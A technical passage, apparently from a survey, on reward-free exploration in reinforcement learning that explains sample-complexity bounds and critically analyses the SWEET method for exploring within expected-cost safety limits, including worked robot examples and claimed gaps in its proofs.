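Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, replaced these many training runs with a single one. Their agent counts how often it has taken action a in state s at step h, written nₕ(s, a). Its model p̂ estimates the probability of each next state s′ as the fraction of those tries that led there. From the counts, the agent calculates how badly the model could misjudge any policy under any reward. With total reward scaled to at most 1 per episode, this error bound is

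Eₕ(s, a) = min{1, √(2β/nₕ(s, a)) + Σ p̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) · max_b Eₕ₊₁(s′, b)},

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and b stands for the next action. The square root is a *visit-count bonus*, which is large for actions the agent has rarely tried. The factor β sets the level of confidence and grows with log(1/δ) and with the number of states. The sum adds the errors that the agent could meet later in the episode.

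In every state, the agent takes the action with the largest error bound, using the bound in place of a reward. It stops when the bound at the starting state is at most ε/2. To see why the threshold is ε/2, suppose that ε is 0.1 and the best policy really earns 0.80. That policy's value in the model is then at least 0.75. The policy that looks best in the model has at least that value there, so it really earns at least 0.70, which is within ε of the best.

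Suppose a robot chooses between two doors and then between two levers in the room behind the door. Each door always leads to the same room, but the robot does not know where the levers will take it. For simplicity, let the bonus be 1/√n. The robot has used the left door 100 times, pulling the levers there 64 and 36 times, and the right door 25 times, pulling the levers there 16 and 9 times. The error bound is 1/10 + 1/6 ≈ 0.27 for the left door and 1/5 + 1/3 ≈ 0.53 for the right door, so the robot goes through the right door and pulls the lever it has tried only 9 times. With ε = 0.4, it stops once it has used each door 146 times and divided its pulls evenly between the levers.

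Kaufmann and colleagues tested their method on a row of 31 states. The agent started in the middle, had 20 steps per episode and moved in the wrong direction 10% of the time. Only the right end gave a reward. An agent that chose its moves at random did not explore the ends, because such a walk reaches either end in fewer than one episode in a thousand. The reward-free agent explored the whole row. An agent that could see the reward explored mainly the right half and needed far less data to find a good policy.

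### How the bounds improved

Three papers published within about five months in 2020 lowered the known bound on how many episodes reward-free exploration needs. The bounds below are for S states, A actions and H steps per episode, with total reward at most 1. They leave out logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as ε shrinks.

- Jin and colleagues: H³S²A/ε²
- Kaufmann and colleagues: H²S²A/ε²
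- Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*: HS²A/ε²

For an episode of 20 steps, the reduction from H³ to H makes the bound 400 times smaller.

Ménard and colleagues got their improvement from a bonus proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action. This bonus shrinks faster, so the agent moves on from an action sooner. After four tries, the bonus is a quarter of what it was after one, whereas a 1/√n bonus would be half. The new bonus measures squared error, and the method adds up the squares over the episode before taking the root. Suppose an episode has 25 steps and the agent has 10,000 samples for each. Adding 25 errors of 1/√10,000 gives 0.25, while the root of the summed squares is 0.05. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the data, a bound five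 times smaller reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of 25, which is H, the number of steps in an episode.

The bounds show how the amount of data grows, but they are a poor guide to how many episodes a real robot would need. The full bound of Ménard and colleagues includes a constant of over two million, multiplied by the square of a logarithm.

For several years, nobody knew whether any method could need fewer episodes than that of Ménard and colleagues. Jin and colleagues had proved that at least S²A/ε² episodes are necessary, which is a factor of H below that method's bound. Ridel and Cohen closed this gap in 2026 by proving a lower bound of HS²A/ε² for environments whose transition probabilities can change from step to step. The method of Ménard and colleagues is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors.

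If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the agent can pool its data from all steps. For this case, Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) reached a sample cost of S²A/ε² in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, so longer episodes add only logarithmic factors.

### Why being ready for every reward costs more

When the agent has a single known reward, the corresponding bound is HSA/ε², smaller by a factor of S, because the agent needs to learn only the average value of what follows each action. To prepare for every possible reward, it has to learn the probabilities of all the next states, since a later reward could depend on the ones the model gets wrong.

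Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 1,000 times. If someone had assigned a reward of 1 to half of the states in advance, the agent's estimate of the action's value would typically be off by about 0.016. But about 37% of the states will not have appeared in the data. If someone now assigns a reward of 1 to only those states, the action is worth 0.37, but the agent estimates its value at 0 and would prefer another action worth 0.10. To reduce the error to 0.016 under the worst possible reward, the agent would need about 640,000 tries.

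Jin and colleagues' lower bound uses an environment where the agent can walk to any of about S places, each with A actions that lead to about S end states with nearly equal probabilities. A reward can make any one of these places the only good destination, so the agent has to learn the actions at all of them. Each of the roughly SA actions takes about S/ε² tries to learn, for a total of about S²A/ε² tries. Ridel and Cohen let the agent wait before it sets out and made the probabilities depend on the time of arrival, so the agent has to learn about H times as many cases.

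Few engineers need to prepare for every possible reward. In *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed that the factor S² falls to S if the rewards come from a list of moderate size, fixed before exploration, and ε is small enough. In *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) removed the condition on ε for an agent that can see the list of M rewards while it explores. The number of episodes then grows only with log M. The table gives the number of episodes needed in an environment with 1,000 states, relative to a single known reward.

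| Rewards the agent must be ready for | Episodes | Relative cost |
|---|---|---:|
| One known reward | HSA/ε² | 1 |
| A million known rewards | HSA · log M/ε² | about 14 |
| Every possible reward | HS²A/ε² | 1,000 |

Chen and Zhang's lower bound contains the smaller of log M and S, where M is the number of rewards and S is the number of states, so the full sample requirement applies only when M is exponential in S. Full reward-free exploration therefore wastes samples for someone who has a list of candidate rewards. It is better suited to engineers who choose each new reward after seeing the results of the last one, since they cannot write the list in advance.

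### When there are too many states to count

None of these bounds helps a robot that sees through a camera. Even a 10-by-10-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible states. The robot may never see the same image twice, so it can learn only by using what different states have in common.

Many theorists study *low-rank* problems for this reason. In such a problem, the probability of each next state has the form

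P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a)μ_d(s′),

where d, the rank, is small. Suppose the robot moves among ten rooms and what it sees next depends only on which room it enters. Then φᵢ(s, a) can be the probability that the action takes it to room i, and μᵢ(s′) the probability of seeing image s′ there. The rank is at most 10, however many images there are.

φ and μ are unknown at the start, but the agent has a set of candidates that includes the true ones, and it picks those that best fit its data. It replaces visit counts with a measure of how much data it has on state-action pairs with similar values of φ.

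Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs*, proved that

H³d²A(d² + A)/ε²

episodes are enough, again up to logarithmic factors. The number of states does not appear. An earlier method had needed H²²d⁷A⁹/ε¹⁰. Cheng and colleagues also proved that at least HdA/ε² episodes are necessary. With 20 steps, rank 10 and four actions, the upper bound is still 416,000 times the lower one, so nobody knows how much data these problems really require.

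If the agent knows φ from the start, the problem is called linear. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) showed that, in linear problems, preparing for every reward may require no more samples than learning for one known reward.

### What a safety constraint forbids

An agent that knows its reward can give up on an action once the action clearly earns little. A reward-free agent has to keep investigating the action, because some later reward might favour it. Suppose the left end of Kaufmann and colleagues' row of states were a cliff. The agent that could see the reward on the right would mostly avoid the cliff, while the reward-free agent would deliberately and repeatedly walk over the edge until it had collected enough data about what happens there.

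In low-rank problems, the agent also relies on random actions. Cheng and colleagues' method follows its exploration policy up to some step and then takes two actions uniformly at random. If one of four actions always causes a crash, about 44% of these episodes end in a crash. With a cost of 1 per crash and a limit of 0.05 on expected cost, the expected cost would be almost nine times the limit.

Huang and colleagues, who developed SWEET to explore within such a limit, point out that forbidding some actions leaves the agent's model less accurate, which can make its final policy worse. They add that the constraint may change between the two phases. For example, a warehouse robot might explore by day under a strict limit on how often it comes near people, then work at night when the building is empty. Its best route at night may lead through places it was rarely allowed to enter while exploring.

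## How can reward-free exploration be kept within a cost limit?

SWEET, the method of Huang and colleagues, lets an agent explore without a reward while keeping the expected cost of every policy it runs within a limit τ. A violation means running a policy whose expected cost exceeds τ, so an individual episode can still cost more than τ without counting as a violation.

The agent knows the cost function from the start, so it can tell what counts as harm, but it has to learn which actions cause it. It also starts with a baseline policy with an expected cost of at most τ − κ, because an agent that knew nothing could not choose its first actions safely. The total reward and the total cost of an episode are each at most 1.

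Suppose a warehouse robot sometimes gets stuck, which incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode. The limit on expected cost is 0.20, and engineers have a policy that gets stuck in at most 10% of episodes. The baseline margin κ is then 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10.

### Starting from the baseline

SWEET needs a measure of the model's uncertainty about each policy π. This measure, U(π), is an upper bound on the error in the model's prediction of π's expected total reward or cost, whatever the reward or cost function is. If the model predicts a cost of 0.12 for a policy and U is 0.07, the policy's true expected cost is between 0.05 and 0.19.

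In its basic form, exploration repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy, which at first is the baseline, and updates its model with the new data.
2. It adds U for the baseline to the model's estimate of the baseline's cost. If the sum is τ − κ̃ or more, the agent returns to step 1 with the baseline.
3. Otherwise, it permits every policy whose estimated cost plus U is at most τ, and picks the permitted policy with the largest U.
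4. If this largest U is at most a threshold T, exploration ends. If not, the agent returns to step 1 with the policy it has picked.

The constant κ̃ is a reserve, smaller than κ, that is used later in the proof. With κ̃ = 0.05, the warehouse robot can try other policies once the baseline's predicted cost plus its U is below 0.15. If the predicted cost is 0.11 and U is 0.06, the sum is 0.17 and the robot keeps running the baseline. This phase ends at the latest when U for the baseline falls below 0.025, because the predicted cost is then below 0.125 and the sum below 0.15.

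After that, the robot may run a policy with a predicted cost of 0.12 and a U of 0.07, but not one with a predicted cost of 0.05 and a U of 0.30, although the second could turn out to be safer. As the robot gathers data, U shrinks and more policies become available.

Other methods use a baseline in a similar way when the agent observes its reward. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, also run the baseline only while the agent is too unsure of its cost. They show that the number of these episodes grows only logarithmically with the total.

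It is also possible to try new policies from the start. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse a method that draws at random, before each episode, between the baseline and a policy the agent wants to learn about. If w is an upper bound on the new policy's cost and exceeds the limit, the method picks the baseline with probability

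(w − τ)/(w − τ + κ).

For the warehouse robot, an untested policy might get stuck every time, so w is 1 and the robot runs the baseline with probability 8/9. It tries the untested policy in one episode out of nine on average, and the expected cost per episode is at most 8/9 × 0.10 + 1/9 × 1 = 0.20. Under SWEET, the robot would learn nothing about the untested policy until it had finished checking the baseline, except in states that both policies visit.

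### Why every episode respects the limit

If the agent runs the baseline, its expected cost is at most τ − κ by assumption. If it runs any other permitted policy π, then

true cost ≤ estimated cost + U(π) ≤ τ.

The first inequality holds because the model's error is at most U(π), and the second is the condition for permitting π. With probability at least 1 − δ, U bounds the model's error for all policies in all rounds at once, so every policy the agent runs during exploration is within the limit.

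In problems with very many states, the agent also has to take some random actions. At each of t steps in an episode, it replaces its chosen action with a random one with probability ε₀. A replacement can add at most 1 to the episode's cost, because the total cost is never more than 1. One such step therefore raises the expected cost by at most ε₀, and t steps raise it by at most ε₀t.

SWEET leaves room for the random actions by permitting only policies whose estimated cost plus U is at most τ − ε₀t. The random actions can then raise the expected cost to at most τ. The baseline also stays within the limit, since SWEET requires ε₀t + κ̃ to be smaller than κ. In this case the baseline's estimated cost plus U must also be below a stricter limit, τ − ε₀t − κ̃.

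The proof holds for any permitted policy, however the agent chose it. If the agent fails to find the most uncertain permitted policy and runs another permitted one, it may learn more slowly, but it stays within the cost limit.

### Learning about forbidden policies

When exploration ends, U is at most T for every permitted policy. *ActSafe* (2024), another paper on exploration under safety constraints, similarly bounds the largest uncertainty of any policy in a safe set. SWEET also has to be accurate about forbidden policies, because a later cost limit may allow them, as it does for the robot that works at night.

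Huang and colleagues solve this by mixing a forbidden policy with the baseline. Imagine that the robot tosses a biased coin before each episode, follows the forbidden policy with probability 0.025 and otherwise follows the baseline. The baseline's estimated cost plus U is at most τ − κ̃, or 0.15. For the forbidden policy, each of the two numbers is at most 1, so their sum is at most 2. If the sum for the mix is the weighted average of these sums, it is at most

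0.975 × 0.15 + 0.025 × 2 ≈ 0.196,

which is within the limit of 0.20. The mix is then a permitted policy, so its U is at most T.

The next step requires U to be *concave*, which means that U for a mix is never smaller than the weighted average of U for its parts. Since U is never negative, U for the mix is at least 0.025 times U for the forbidden policy. With T = 0.001, this gives

U(forbidden policy) ≤ 0.001/0.025 = 0.04.

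In general, the agent can mix in any policy with probability κ̃/2, so once exploration has ended, U is at most 2T/κ̃ for every policy. SWEET keeps the reserve κ̃ because, if the baseline were already at the limit, the agent could not mix in even a small share of a policy that exceeds it.

Concavity also means that U for the mix can be larger than the weighted average, so the mix may exceed the limit. If it does, the proof reduces the share of the forbidden policy until U for the mix equals the original weighted average. This does not raise the estimated cost, because the forbidden policy has the higher estimated cost of the two. The mix is therefore permitted, and the rest of the argument holds.

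This assumes that the model's estimated cost for the forbidden policy is at least as high as for the baseline, which must be true here. If the estimate were lower, the policy could be forbidden only because of a large U. Adding more of it to the mix would then lower the estimated cost, and the robot could continue until the mix's U reached κ̃, which is 0.05, without exceeding the limit. Those mixes would be permitted, but no permitted policy has a U above 0.001 at this point.

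Huang and colleagues then tighten the bound by repeating the argument with the lowest-cost policy in place of the baseline. Suppose the robot can avoid all cost by standing still, so the safety margin Δ is 0.20. Since U is at most 0.04 for every policy, the estimated cost of standing still plus its U is at most 0.08, which is 0.12 below the limit. Using 0.12 instead of κ̃ gives a bound of 0.002/0.12, or about 0.017. Repeating the argument again gives 0.012, and further repetitions bring the bound toward about 0.0113. The robot doesn't have to know which policy has the lowest cost, because only the proof uses that policy.

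The mix also appears only in the proof, so the agent never has to construct it. Kitamura and colleagues similarly use a mix of the baseline and the best safe policy to show that their agent always has a good enough policy to choose from.

The argument depends on a limit on expected cost. Because the robot is allowed to get stuck occasionally, it can learn about a policy that always gets stuck. If the constraint forbade ever entering an unsafe state, the robot could not follow such a policy even a tiny fraction of the time. For an agent near a cliff, SWEET makes falls rare enough to meet the limit, but the agent may still have to fall a number of times to learn what happens there.

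### Planning under a new limit

In the planning phase, the agent receives a reward, a cost function and a limit τ*. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost plus U is at most τ*. By the same inequality as before, this policy's true expected cost is at most τ*, so it is strictly feasible even if τ* differs from the old limit.

Let u be the largest value of U for any policy after exploration. If planning has no cost limit, the agent loses at most 2u of reward, for the same reason as in the method of Kaufmann and colleagues. For the robot, u = 0.0113, so the loss is at most about 0.023.

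A cost limit adds a further loss, because the best safe policy may use up the whole limit and then fail the check once the agent adds U. Huang and colleagues show that mixing in the cheapest policy with a probability of 3u/Δ* is enough to pass, where Δ* is the safety margin under the new limit. This gives up at most that share of the reward, so the total loss is at most

3u/Δ* + 2u.

With Δ* = 0.20, the robot could lose up to 0.19, which is a lot when the total reward is at most 1. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, SWEET would set T to 0.0004 instead of 0.001. If the new limit is barely above the lowest possible cost, Δ* is small and the model has to be even more accurate.

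### The truncated value function

To build U, Huang and colleagues add up the bonuses for rarely tried actions that a policy would collect in the model. Early in training, a single bonus can be in the thousands, although the model's prediction for a policy with a total reward of at most 1 cannot be off by more than 1. They therefore limit the sum to 1 at every state. With b as the bonus and p̂ as the model's estimate of the transition probabilities, the *truncated value* V̄ of a policy π is

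Q̄ₕ(s, a) = bₕ(s, a) + Σ p̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) · V̄ₕ₊₁(s′),

V̄ₕ(s) = min{1, Σ πₕ(a | s) · Q̄ₕ(s, a)},

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The calculation starts at the end of the episode, where V̄ is 0, and works backwards to the starting state.

Researchers more often clip each action's value before averaging over the policy's actions. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025), for example, caps each value at the number of steps left in the episode. Huang and colleagues average before clipping, because clipping first can make the function non-concave.

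Suppose a robot takes the left or the right corridor to the same room and then pulls lever A or lever B. The right corridor and lever A each have a bonus of 1, while the left corridor and lever B have none. A robot that always goes left and pulls A collects 1, as does one that always goes right and pulls B. Concavity requires an equal mix of these two policies to have a value of at least 1.

To give the mix a value, the method replaces it with a single policy that takes each action in each state as often as the mix does. In Zuo and Stradi's formula, this policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the expected number of times the mix takes it there, divided by the expected number of visits to the state. Here, the new policy picks each corridor half the time and each lever half the time, whichever corridor it came through. The lever is therefore worth 0.5 on average, so the left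 corridor is worth 0.5 and the right corridor 1.5.

Suppose the robot's two action values are 0.5 and 1.5, and values are clipped at 1. If the robot clips before averaging, the values become 0.5 and 1, and their average is 0.75. This is below 1, so the function isn't concave. If it averages first, it gets (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1, and clipping changes nothing.

This solves the problem for episodes of two steps but not for longer ones. Suppose the robot gets the bonus for the right corridor one step later, while it is in the corridor. The corridor is now a state, and its value of 1.5 is clipped to 1 before the values of the two corridors are averaged at the start. The average is again 0.75, so the truncated value is not concave either. The error in Huang and colleagues' proof of concavity is in the last step, which replaces the clipped value of the next state with the unclipped one.

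The error affects the claim that U is small for forbidden policies, and therefore the guarantee for the final policy. It does not affect safety during exploration, because the proof of safety does not use concavity. It seems possible to repair the argument about U by having the agent actually toss a coin before each episode, as in the method that Zuo and Stradi analyse, and defining V̄ for the mix as the average over the coin's outcomes. This average is always concave and still bounds the model's error for the mix. In the example, both outcomes have a value of 1, so the mix does too.

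### A version for finite problems and a version for low-rank ones

Huang and colleagues work out SWEET in detail for problems with a finite list of states and for low-rank problems, where a small number of features determines what happens next. The two versions differ in several ways:

| | Finite version | Low-rank version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Counts of observed transitions | Best-fitting candidate model |
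| Episodes per round | 1 | H |
| Random actions | None | At up to two steps, with probability κ/6 each |
| Reserve κ̃ | κ/2 | κ/3 |
| Uncertainty U | 4√V̄ | V̄ plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds |

In the finite version, the bonus is proportional to H/n, where n is the number of tries. As in the method of Ménard and colleagues, the bonus measures squared error, so U contains a square root. For U to fall to 0.001, V̄ must fall to about 0.00000006. The formula for V̄ also multiplies the value of the next state by 1 + 1/H to allow for some of the model's error. Over an episode, this compounds to a factor of at most 2.72.

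The formula 4√V̄ can be as large as 4, but the bound 2T/κ̃ assumes that U is at most 1. Capping U at 1 fixes this and is harmless, since no prediction can be off by more than 1.

Only the low-rank version needs random actions, because the bonuses in the finite version lead the agent to actions it has rarely tried. In each round, the low-rank version runs one episode for every step h and may take random actions at steps h − 1 and h. With κ = 0.10, SWEET takes each of these random actions with probability 1/60. If one of four actions always causes a crash, the random actions would cause a crash in about 0.8% of episodes, compared with 44% for the method of Cheng and colleagues.

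The low-rank version divides the baseline margin into three equal parts. One covers the random actions, one is the reserve κ̃, and one allows for the model's uncertainty about the baseline. With a smaller κ, the agent takes random actions less often, so it takes longer to collect the data they provide.

Its bonus for a state-action pair with features φ is

min{1, α̂ · √(φᵀM⁻¹φ)},

where α̂ is a constant and M is a matrix that adds up φφᵀ over past data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose, as in the example with the camera, that φ indicates which of ten rooms an action leads to. Then M has the number of recorded moves to each room on its diagonal, and the bonus shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number for that room. The robot can be certain about an image it has never seen, as long as it has enough data on moves to the same room.

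### Can a computer find these policies?

For a single policy in a finite problem, the agent can calculate the estimated cost and U with one backward pass through the model. This takes about HS²A operations. With 20 steps, 1,000 states and four actions, that is 80 million, which a computer can do quickly.

Searching all permitted policies for the one with the largest U is much harder. An ordinary CMDP with a known model is a linear program, because reward and cost are both linear in the visit frequencies, which are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state at each step. Standard software can solve large linear programs. But U is not linear, and the concavity that SWEET's proof relies on makes the search harder because it can make the set of permitted policies non-convex, meaning that a mix of two permitted policies may be forbidden.

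For example, suppose the limit on estimated cost plus U is 0.20. One policy has an estimated cost of 0.20 and a U of 0, and another has an estimated cost of 0.16 and a U of 0.04, so both are just permitted. In the finite version, the second policy has a V̄ of 0.0001. If an equal mix of the two has their average V̄, 0.00005, its U is about 0.028. Its estimated cost is 0.18, so the sum is about 0.208 and the mix is forbidden. The set of permitted policies is therefore not convex, and a standard solver can stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

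Huang and colleagues don't give a method for this search. Trying every policy is infeasible even in small problems. With 10 states, four actions and five steps, there are 4⁵⁰ (about 10³⁰) policies that never randomise. An approximate search would keep the agent safe, as long as it calculated the cost and U of its chosen policy correctly. But it might miss a policy that is still very uncertain and end exploration too soon, in which case the guarantee for the final policy would not hold.

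Planning has the same difficulty if the agent uses a separate U for each policy. In a finite problem, it could avoid this by using the largest uncertainty, u, for all of them. The constraint then becomes

estimated cost ≤ τ* − u,

which is an ordinary CMDP constraint, so the agent can solve the problem as a linear program. The final policy is still strictly feasible, and its loss of reward stays within the same bound.

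Kitamura and colleagues point out that linear programs also become impractical in large problems, because their size grows with the number of states. For linear problems with a known φ, they replaced the linear program with a search for a single number that weighs reward against cost. Their algorithm narrows down this number by repeatedly halving an interval, and its running time does not depend on the number of states. The algorithm relies on the agent observing a reward, so it does not directly solve SWEET's search for the most uncertain policy.

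The low-rank version needs even more computation. The agent has to find the model that best fits its data from a set of candidates that may be enormous. Huang and colleagues assume that a routine for this search exists, as is common in this area. The agent also has to calculate U over a state space that may be too large to list. Their low-rank result therefore establishes how much data is enough, but leaves open how to do the computation.

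## Is the extra sample cost of safe reward-free exploration close to nothing?

Huang and colleagues claim in the title of their paper that safe exploration incurs nearly no additional sample complexity. In their formulas, the amount of data does grow with the required accuracy and the number of states in the same way as it does without a safety constraint. But it also depends on the safety margins, and ordinary margins can multiply the number of episodes by several hundred.

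### The bound for finite problems

With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, SWEET finishes exploring after at most

HS²A/(Δ²u²) + HS²A/κ²

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The second term covers the episodes at the start in which the agent runs only the baseline policy, because it is still too unsure of the baseline's cost. The smaller the baseline margin κ, the more precisely the agent has to know that cost.

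The first term covers the rest of exploration. Δ is the safety margin while the agent explores, which is the gap between the cost limit and the lowest expected cost any policy can reach. The letter u stands for the largest uncertainty that the model may still have about any policy at the end. Huang and colleagues set u to the smallest of five quantities, but three of them can never be the smallest, which leaves

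u = min{εΔ_min/5, κ/16}.

Here ε is the permitted loss of reward, and Δ_min is the smallest safety margin the agent must be ready for in exploration or planning.

The squares in the first term come from a limit on the total bonus the agent can collect. After n tries, the bonus for an action is proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only logarithmically, so the total bonus also grows slowly. Exploration continues as long as the uncertainty 4√V̄ of the chosen policy exceeds the threshold T = Δu/2, so each of these episodes adds at least T²/16 to the total. Halving T therefore roughly quadruples the maximum number of episodes.

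### The case for "nearly no additional"

When Huang and colleagues remove the constraint by setting all costs to zero and all margins to 1, their bound becomes HS²A/ε². This matches the bound of Ménard and colleagues, the best one for exploring without a constraint. With the constraint, the number of episodes still grows with 1/ε².

Theorists usually compare methods by such rates and treat fixed features of the problem, such as the margins, as constants. The claim is fair by that standard, because the factor by which safety multiplies the data does not depend on the number of states, S. Preparing for every reward instead of a single one multiplies the data by S.

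The comparison with the constraint switched off shows that SWEET wastes little data in that setting, but it provides little evidence about how many extra samples a safety constraint requires.

Even that comparison has a problem, because the proof drops a factor of H. The bonus for one action in one state at one step is proportional to H/n, so over N episodes it adds up to about H · log N. There are HSA combinations of step, state and action, which makes the total about H²SA · log N, but the last line of the proof has only HSA. With the factor restored, the bound without a constraint is H²S²A/ε², which equals the bound of Kaufmann and colleagues and is H times that of Ménard and colleagues. The bound with a constraint is missing the same factor, so the factor cancels when we compare SWEET's two bounds.

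### How the margins multiply the bound

If only exploration has a cost limit, the constraint multiplies the leading term by 1/Δ². In the proof, a forbidden policy can be mixed into the safest one only with a weight of about Δ/2, so T has to be smaller than u by that factor.

A cost limit in planning adds a factor of 1/Δ_min² to the sample complexity, because staying strictly within the limit can reduce the final policy's reward by an amount that grows with u/Δ_min.

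The table shows the multiplier when the two margins are equal and ε is small enough that κ does not affect u.

| Safety margin | Limit on exploration only | Limit on planning too |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 625 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 160,000 |

For a full example, suppose a warehouse robot may get stuck in at most 30% of episodes. Its baseline policy gets stuck in 20% and the most careful policy in 10%. Then τ = 0.3, κ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2. Let Δ_min also be 0.2, and let ε be 0.1. The two candidates for u are 0.004 and 0.00625, so u = 0.004, and the leading term contains

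1/(0.2² × 0.004²) = 1,562,500.

Without a constraint, all the margins are 1 and u is 0.02, which gives

1/(1² × 0.02²) = 2,500.

The constraint therefore raises the leading term 625-fold. With the same number of episodes, an unconstrained agent could reach an accuracy of 0.004 instead of 0.1.

Time spent on the baseline accounts for the 1/κ² term, which is less than 0.03% of the total here, even with the larger constant from the proof. Nearly all of the extra data is used to learn about policies the robot is not allowed to run and to keep the final policy strictly within its limit.

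A small κ can matter more when planning has no cost limit. An accuracy of 0.1 would then require only u = 0.05, but the proof also requires u to be at most κ/16, or 0.00625, which multiplies the leading term by 64. Until ε falls below 0.0125, κ alone determines how long the robot explores. Huang and colleagues correctly describe the baseline's effect as a separate term that does not depend on ε, but in this example that term is far larger than the one that does.

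Engineers also have to know the safety margins to set SWEET's threshold. If they know only κ, they can be sure that Δ is at least as large, because the baseline stays κ below the limit. If planning keeps the same limit, they can use 0.1 for both margins, but the multiplier then rises from 625 to 10,000.

### Upper bounds are not measured costs

The figure of 625 comes from comparing two upper bounds, and a real robot might need far fewer episodes than either. Both bounds are too large to help an engineer plan an experiment. For a toy problem with 10 states, four actions, five steps and a 5% chance of failure, the constants from the proof give a bound of about 5 × 10¹⁴ episodes without the constraint and 4 × 10¹⁷ with it. A simulator running a million episodes per second would take 16 years to complete the first number and about 14,000 years to complete the second.

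Some of the multiplier may come from the proof rather than from the problem. For example, the proof allows for a forbidden policy whose estimated cost and uncertainty are both 1, the maximum, although few policies are likely to be that bad on both counts. A better proof or a better method could reduce the multiplier. SWEET's theorem thus gives an upper limit on the extra samples that safety requires, and the true number could be anywhere below it.

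Experiments could show how many episodes SWEET needs on typical problems, but Huang and colleagues report none. The obvious test would be to run SWEET on a small grid world with and without the cost limit and compare how many episodes it takes to stop. Someone would first have to find a practical way to search for the most uncertain permitted policy.

### Random actions make low-rank problems costlier

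For low-rank problems of rank d, the bound is

H³d⁴A²/(κ²Δ²u²) + H³d⁴A²/κ⁴,

again without constants and logarithmic factors. In this version, u is the smaller of εΔ_min/5 and κ/24. With the constraint switched off, the bound becomes H³d⁴A²/ε², which was lower than any earlier bound for reward-free exploration in such problems. Cheng and colleagues later lowered it further.

The baseline margin κ now multiplies the main term, because the random actions this version relies on use up part of that margin. With κ = 0.1, each of the two random actions has probability 1/60, so both occur in one episode in 3,600. Halving κ makes this four times as rare, so the agent needs four times as many episodes to see the same combinations of actions.

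In the warehouse example, u is still 0.004, and the extra factor of 1/κ² = 100 raises the multiplier from 625 to 62,500. That factor is partly due to rounding up. An earlier line of the proof has a tighter expression, in which the factor is about 27 for a problem with rank 10 and four actions, so the multiplier would be about 17,000. With either multiplier, it is hard to say that safety requires almost no extra samples.

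### Exploring freely and planning safely

*A simple reward-free approach to constrained reinforcement learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) applies the constraint only after exploration. Huang and colleagues point out that this approach does not guarantee safety during exploration.

A constraint on the final policy requires no extra exploration if that policy may exceed the cost limit τ by ε. A cost function is mathematically just another reward function, so data that are good enough for every reward are also good enough for every cost. Suppose the model predicts the total reward and cost of any policy to within ε/2. The agent can then pick the policy with the highest predicted reward among those with a predicted cost of at most τ + ε/2. The best safe policy is among them, so the agent loses at most ε of reward, and the true cost of its choice is at most τ + ε. The large multipliers in SWEET's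 bound come from requiring the agent to stay safe during exploration and the final policy to stay strictly within the limit.

### Counting violations at every step

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) studies an agent that has no baseline policy and does not know which states are unsafe. The agent commits a violation when it enters an unsafe state, which is one whose cost exceeds a threshold. The paper sums the excess over all violations, so safe steps cannot offset unsafe ones.

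The agent starts out assuming every state is safe. As it explores, it marks states whose measured cost is clearly above the threshold and records which states have followed each action. It then works backwards, much like the algorithm behind the water tank's shield. If every action in a state has led to a marked state at least once, the agent marks that state too. Among the actions that still look safe, it takes the one with the greatest uncertainty.

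With rewards of at most 1 per step, this takes at most about

(H⁴SA/ε² + H²S²A/ε) · (S + log(1/δ))

episodes. The first term in the brackets gives the bound of Kaufmann and colleagues on this scale, and the second is the price of a safe final policy. With 1,000 states and 20 steps, the second term adds 25% when ε is 0.1 and 2.5% when ε is 0.01. No safety margin appears in the formula, so "nearly no additional" would describe this result well.

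The agent pays in violations instead. Over N steps, their total is at most about

S²AH² + √(SN).

The first term covers actions that lead to a state not yet on the agent's list. This can happen at most S²AH times, and each time the agent may spend up to H steps in danger. For 1,000 states, four actions and 20 steps, this term is 1.6 billion, which is too large to protect a real robot. The second term grows more slowly than the number of steps, so violations become rarer over time. For agents that observe a reward, Xiong and colleagues proved that any method that learns reasonably well must have violations on the order of √(SN) in some environment.

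The final policy may also have a small expected violation, up to ε. In small simulations, the final policies' violations fell to zero, while those of Kaufmann and colleagues' method, which ignores the constraint, did not. These tests compared the final policies' rewards and violations, so they do not show how many extra episodes safety required.

### Several objectives and an estimation phase

An agent may have several objectives, such as finishing quickly and saving energy, without knowing how much each will matter. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) let such an agent explore first and then compute a safe policy for any weighting of the objectives. The agent observes a noisy reward for each objective as it explores, so it does not have to prepare for every possible reward.

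Before each episode, the algorithm chooses at random between a known safe policy and a new one, as in the method Zuo and Stradi analyse. With high probability, every policy it runs keeps its expected cost within the limit. Its main calculation is a convex optimisation problem, which is much easier to solve than SWEET's search for the most uncertain policy.

The sample bound is again proportional to 1/ε², with a large multiplier for safety. If κ is the known policy's margin as a fraction of the highest possible cost, the number of episodes grows with

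S⁴A/(κ⁴ε²),

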